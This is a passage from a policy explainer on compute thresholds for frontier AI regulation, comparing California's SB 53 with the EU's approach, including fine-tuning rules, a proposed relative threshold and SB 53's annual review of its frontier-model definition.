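Critics attack both approaches from opposite sides. Opponents of SB 53 included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and critics of AI safety law in general say that adopting safeguards early, on thin evidence, could hold back innovation. The bill's narrow reach is a response to them, but it also leaves out the cheap, capable models that o1 and R1 showed to be possible. Legislators acknowledged this in the law's findings, which state that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

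Heim and Koessler objected to counting fine-tuning because developers would have to re-measure compute after every change. That burden seems small for a company adding up its own RL runs, and the EU's one-third rule removes most of the burden for everyone else. The EU accepts that its rule will miss modifications that use little compute but greatly improve a model.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a relative threshold instead. Every three months, a regulator would look up the largest model trained so far and cover any new model within a factor of ten of it. If the largest had taken 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and the model in the first example would be covered even without its RL. R1 would have been covered only if the largest model at the time had taken less than 4 × 10^25 operations.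 A relative threshold would still be no better than a fixed one at covering small models that perform like large ones.

The Commission can revise its threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and can add other measures. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25. Orrick compared the draft and final guidelines in *EU Commission* (2025) and expected the guidelines to keep changing with the technology.

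SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department can recommend a measure other than training compute, but only legislators can adopt it. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the measure is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are close to the working group's three criteria, and they favour training compute. Testing what a model can do after long reasoning would measure the danger more directly, but nobody can run such a test before the model exists.
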